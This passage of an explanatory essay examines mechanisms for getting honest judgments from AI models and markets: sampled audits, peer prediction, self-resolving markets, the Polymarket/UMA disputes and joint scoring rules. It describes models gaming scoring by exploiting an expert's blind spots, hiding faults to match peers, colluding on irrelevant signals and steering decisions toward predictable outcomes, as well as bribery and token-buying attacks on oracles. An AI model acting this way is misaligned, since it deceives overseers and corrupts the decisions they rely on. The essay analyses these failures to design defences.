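A company that can't afford to have an expert review every answer can pay for reviews of a random sample. Suppose a review costs $200 and always finds an error if there is one. Auditing one answer in twenty costs $10 per answer on average, but it catches only one error in twenty, so the intermediary's stake has to be twenty times as large as under a full audit.

Sampling also works with proper scoring rules. If the company audits one forecast in twenty and multiplies its Brier penalty by twenty, the expected penalty is the same as if it had audited them all, so the intermediary still does best by reporting honestly. The intermediary must not know in advance which answers the company will audit. The sample should also include changes that the company held back, which an expert could test on a copy of the system. Otherwise the intermediary could avoid every penalty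 by rejecting anything doubtful.

However, the scoring also rewards a model for predicting the expert's mistakes. Suppose a model assigns a 100% chance that a change contains a subtle fault, and an 80% chance that the expert will miss it. The model minimises its expected penalty by reporting an 80% chance that the change is safe.

### Paying models to predict one another

If nobody can check the answers, the company can still compare them with one another. The simplest scheme rewards models for agreeing, much as the TRUST auditing framework rewards votes that match the consensus.

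Suppose 90% of software changes are safe, and two models each reach the right verdict 80% of the time, with independent errors. When one model finds a fault, the finding could be a false alarm, and by Bayes' rule there is a 62% chance that the other model will say "safe". If the company pays $1 for matching verdicts, the first model's expected payment is $0.62 for hiding the fault and $0.38 for reporting it.

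Peer prediction instead pays a model for how much its answer helps to predict another model's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version in which the payment is

ln[Pr(the other's answer, given this one) / Pr(the other's answer)].

In the example, an honest model says "unsafe" 26% of the time overall, but 38% of the time when the other model has said "unsafe". The same calculation for each pair of verdicts gives these payments:

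| This model's verdict | Other model says "safe" | Other model says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Unsafe | −0.18 | +0.39 |

Agreeing on "unsafe" earns a higher reward because it is less likely to happen by chance. A model that finds a fault now gains an average of 0.037 by reporting it and loses an average of 0.036 by hiding it. A model that finds nothing gains an average of 0.005 by saying so and loses an average of 0.060 by inventing a fault. Each model therefore does best by reporting honestly, provided the other one does too.

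The scoring still rewards shared mistakes. If both models miss the same fault, both say "safe" and each gains 0.06, but if one of them finds it, each loses 0.18. This is a serious limitation for language models because their errors overlap so much.

Models could also earn more by agreeing to report something irrelevant. Suppose both labeled short changes "safe" and long ones "unsafe", and half the changes were short. Each model's verdict would perfectly predict the other's. Once the company's probabilities reflected this, each model would earn ln 2, or 0.69, per change, about fifty times the average for honest reporting.

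Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. But the proof assumes that a model can base its report only on its own answer to the question, which rules out a secret code based on length. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. A second theorem relaxes that assumption for large, varied groups, but neither theorem covers collusion.

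Their experiments are more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of a model answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. A 135-million-parameter model estimated how well each answer predicted the others, and these estimates were used as scores for further training. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter judge rate the answers directly.

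In separate tests, AI judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. It is a promising way for a weak model to help supervise a strong one, but three of the four copies in the training experiment were trying to answer honestly. A panel whose members mostly share a false belief would be a much harder test.

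### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also pay traders even if no one knows the truth. In one design, each forecaster's score depends on the report of a later participant who has seen more evidence. Suppose a model puts the probability of safety at 0.70, and gives a 2/3 chance that the later participant will report 0.90 and a 1/3 chance of 0.30. The expected report is also 0.70, so the model minimises its expected penalty by honestly reporting 0.70. Hubinger's market-making proposal similarly scores predictions against a person's final belief.

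Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, propose a play-money market on a scientific hypothesis, with a chat attached. A random draw settles the market. If the final price is 0.80, contracts on the hypothesis pay out with 80% probability, so on average a contract is worth its final price. A trader with new evidence can buy at 0.50, post the evidence in the chat, and profit when others push the price up.

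Their argument depends on the chat. Suppose a result has three equally likely explanations. One expert has privately ruled out the second, and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a probability of 1/2. If they exchange only those numbers, each may assume the other has ruled out the same explanation and stay at 1/2. If they exchange their evidence, both will know that the first explanation is right.

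The case for this market is mainly theoretical. Osipov and Osipov cite a laboratory experiment with people in which market prices matched the correct probability whenever all the information was public, but failed to combine private information about half the time. This supports making the evidence public, but it doesn't support the random draw. Under the draw, traders who all expect a price of 1 can produce that price whether or not the hypothesis is true.

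### The Polymarket disputes

Disputed prediction markets show how settlement can fail when large sums depend on it, though the evidence comes from people betting on public events and not from AI judgments. Polymarket, an exchange that runs on a blockchain, uses a separate system called UMA to settle many of its markets:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it becomes final.
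3. A challenger puts up an equal bond. On Polymarket, a first challenge can restart the process, and a later one can send the question to a vote.
4. People who have staked UMA's digital tokens vote in proportion to their holdings. An outcome needs 65% of the vote to pass.

Most proposed outcomes go unchallenged. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposals, about 1%. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 UMA votes ended in a verdict of "too early", meaning someone had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed one.

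In March 2025, Polymarket had a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to Liu and colleagues, the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement when somebody proposed resolving the market as "yes". Another participant challenged the proposal, but the vote upheld it. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that one of UMA's five largest stakers, with about 1.3 million tokens, had voted "yes", and that UMA's supporters denied this was an attack. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution* reports that Polymarket acknowledged the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds.

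The survey *SoK* (2025) found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question. One person can own several wallets, so control may have been even more concentrated. UMA also gives voters a reason to side with the majority, which in effect pays them for plain agreement. Voters usually coordinate on the truth because it is the obvious answer, but *SoK* notes that they may be afraid to vote for it if a large holder visibly backs a false answer.

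A larger dispute that summer concerned whether President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine would wear a suit before July. At a NATO summit in June, he wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. Traders had bet more than $160 million on the answer, according to 404 Media. The market first resolved to "yes", but UMA settled it as "no" after a challenge. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that users alleged manipulation after both decisions, and that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

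These disputes need different remedies. Liu and colleagues treat the mineral deal as a clear question that was answered wrongly, which better voting safeguards could prevent. They class the suit market as ambiguous, so penalising voters for a "wrong" answer makes little sense. Clearer wording could have helped, but ambiguity is hard to eliminate. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over the meaning of "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A company that asks its models whether a change is "safe" could have the same problem.

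### What changed afterwards

In August 2025, UMA's voters approved a new contract for Polymarket's markets. It restricts proposals to an approved list of participants, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. UMA says that to qualify, a proposer needs at least five proposals in the previous six months and an accuracy above 95%. Under *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the text of the rule change, disputes still go to UMA's token holders.

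UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison, though changes in the kinds of markets between the two periods could explain part of the drop. A list of accurate proposers is a sensible remedy for premature proposals, and it might have kept the mineral deal question from reaching a vote. But it does not limit a large holder's power once a vote begins. A critic described in the Polymarket Guide similarly argued that the problem was verifying proposals, not making them.

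Polymarket also has influence over answers that are put to a vote, because a market's rules can change after it opens. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications in a dataset of about 185,000 questions. Most came after the system had created a request for an outcome but before anyone had proposed one. A clarification can make a vote fairer by settling an ambiguity early, but it can also decide which traders win.

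### Settlement by a responsible exchange

Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, settles its own markets. This makes responsibility clearer, because customers and regulators know which company made a bad decision. Nobody can take over the process by buying tokens. But customers have to trust Kalshi's staff, who must settle every market, including the routine ones.

Liu and colleagues classify this design as protecting against both honest errors and manipulation. That classification depends on the operator being honest and competent. They do not compare Kalshi's error rate with UMA's. An exchange usually earns fees whichever side wins, so it has less reason to cheat than a bookmaker that settles bets against itself. The risk of cheating is greater if the exchange or an affiliate trades in its markets, or if the exchange wants to please a large customer.

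Kalshi and UMA both use people to settle disputes, but an AI system could do some of this work, a possibility that Kota and *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) explore. Someone would still have to choose the model, write its instructions and hear appeals, and that person would become a target for bribes.

### Does control cost more than it is worth?

A settlement system can deter a rational attacker only if controlling the answer costs more than the attacker would gain. Suppose the answer is clearly "no", and "yes" contracts trade at $0.02. An attacker buys a million of them for $20,000. If the attacker can force a "yes" settlement, the contracts pay $1 million, for a profit of $980,000.

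Liu and colleagues turn this into a minimum stake. If an attacker could gain *G* and needs a fraction α of the votes, the voters on that question must together risk at least

*G*/α.

If an attacker would gain $980,000 and the threshold is 65%, voters need about $1.5 million in tokens. If ten such questions are open at once, voters need about $15 million, because an attacker can lose the same token only once.

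Of 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets, 24 would have required more stake than all UMA's voters had available. This calculation probably overstates an attacker's potential gain, because it uses the total value of open positions and nobody is likely to own all the contracts on one side. But it also overstates the loss. UMA penalises voters in the minority, so an attacker who wins the vote keeps the stake and loses money only if the token's price falls. An attacker with $10 million of tokens would lose $500,000 if the price fell by 5%, leaving a profit of $480,000 in the example. *SoK* notes that the lower price would also make the next attack cheaper.

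Bribery may cost less than buying tokens. Suppose voters earn $10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises $11 to anyone who votes for the wrong answer and ends up in the minority. Voting for the wrong answer now pays $10 if it wins and $11 if it loses, while voting for the right answer pays at most $10. If voters believe the promise and care only about money, they will all choose the wrong answer, and the attacker will owe nothing.

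Liu and colleagues propose adding a trusted reviewer above the voters. After a vote, anyone could appeal by posting a bond. If the reviewer found that the voters had upheld a clearly false answer, those voters would lose their stakes, and the money would compensate the traders they had harmed. The settlement would stand, so traders could be sure of their payouts.

The proposal would also pay voters enough to check the evidence. In simulations, 99% of the markets that met the stake requirement needed no more than about $120 in total payments when checking cost each voter $1 on average, and $480 when it cost $4. These sums are small compared with the money at risk, but the security proof assumes that someone appeals every corrupt decision and that the reviewer always decides correctly. The design therefore still relies on an honest intermediary alongside the open vote.

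The same weak points apply to systems that combine AI judgments:

| Weak point | Open vote | Single intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate identities | A supplier enters the same model under several names | Copies can make an opinion look more widely shared than it is |
| Bribery | The attacker needs enough votes to win | The attacker needs one party |
| Conflict of interest | Voters hold bets on the answer | The intermediary earns money from the party it judges |
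| Collusion | Voters agree on a false answer | The intermediary and a supplier share the gain |

Weighting votes by money removes the advantage of voting under several names, but lets a rich participant buy control. Giving each participant one vote removes the advantage of wealth but rewards voting under several names, so it requires a way to verify identities. A company that chooses its own panel can verify them fairly easily.

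### Forecasts that change the outcome

A participant can also change the event itself rather than corrupt its settlement. For example, a candidate who had bet on losing could deliberately campaign badly. In April 2026, Kalshi banned and fined a handful of political candidates for betting on themselves, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

A forecast can have a similar effect if somebody acts on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If a model predicts 90%, the patient gets the care, the risk falls to 20%, and the model's expected Brier penalty is 0.65. If it predicts exactly 70%, the patient gets no extra care and the risk stays at 90%, but the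 expected penalty is only 0.13, the lowest the model can get.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and score only the forecast for the option it chooses. But an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.16 for the 20% risk with extra care and 0.09 for the 90% risk without it, because the outcome is more predictable at 90%. The model can therefore lower its expected penalty by falsely forecasting that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital would then withhold the care and never find out that the forecast was false.

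Hudson's solution is to score two or more models against one another. With two models, each receives its own score minus its rival's. A more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither model gains by steering the hospital towards it. The hospital considers only the most favourable forecast for each treatment and picks the treatment with the better one.

If one model falsely says that the risk with extra care is 95% and its rival honestly says 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the honest model expects to beat the liar by (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.56. If the liar instead claimed that withholding care would cut the risk to 5%, the hospital would withhold it and the liar would lose by (0.90 − 0.05)² = 0.72. Hudson proves that the decision-maker gets its preferred action in every equilibrium, and that no other kind of scoring rule that treats all models, actions and outcomes alike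 can achieve this.

The proof assumes that every model knows the true probabilities. Shared false beliefs are a problem here too. If two models both wrongly report 95%, each scores zero, just as they would if both reported the true probability. In theory, one of them could profit by correcting the error, but it would first have to detect it.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Under ordinary training, the networks learned to steer decisions towards predictable outcomes. Their forecasts for the chosen actions improved, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Training with joint scores prevented this. It also removed the steering behavior from networks that had already learned it, and one version did so faster than training on forecasts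 that could not affect decisions.

Nobody appears to have tried this with language models on real decisions. The software company would also need to audit some of the changes it held back, so that those decisions had an outcome to score.
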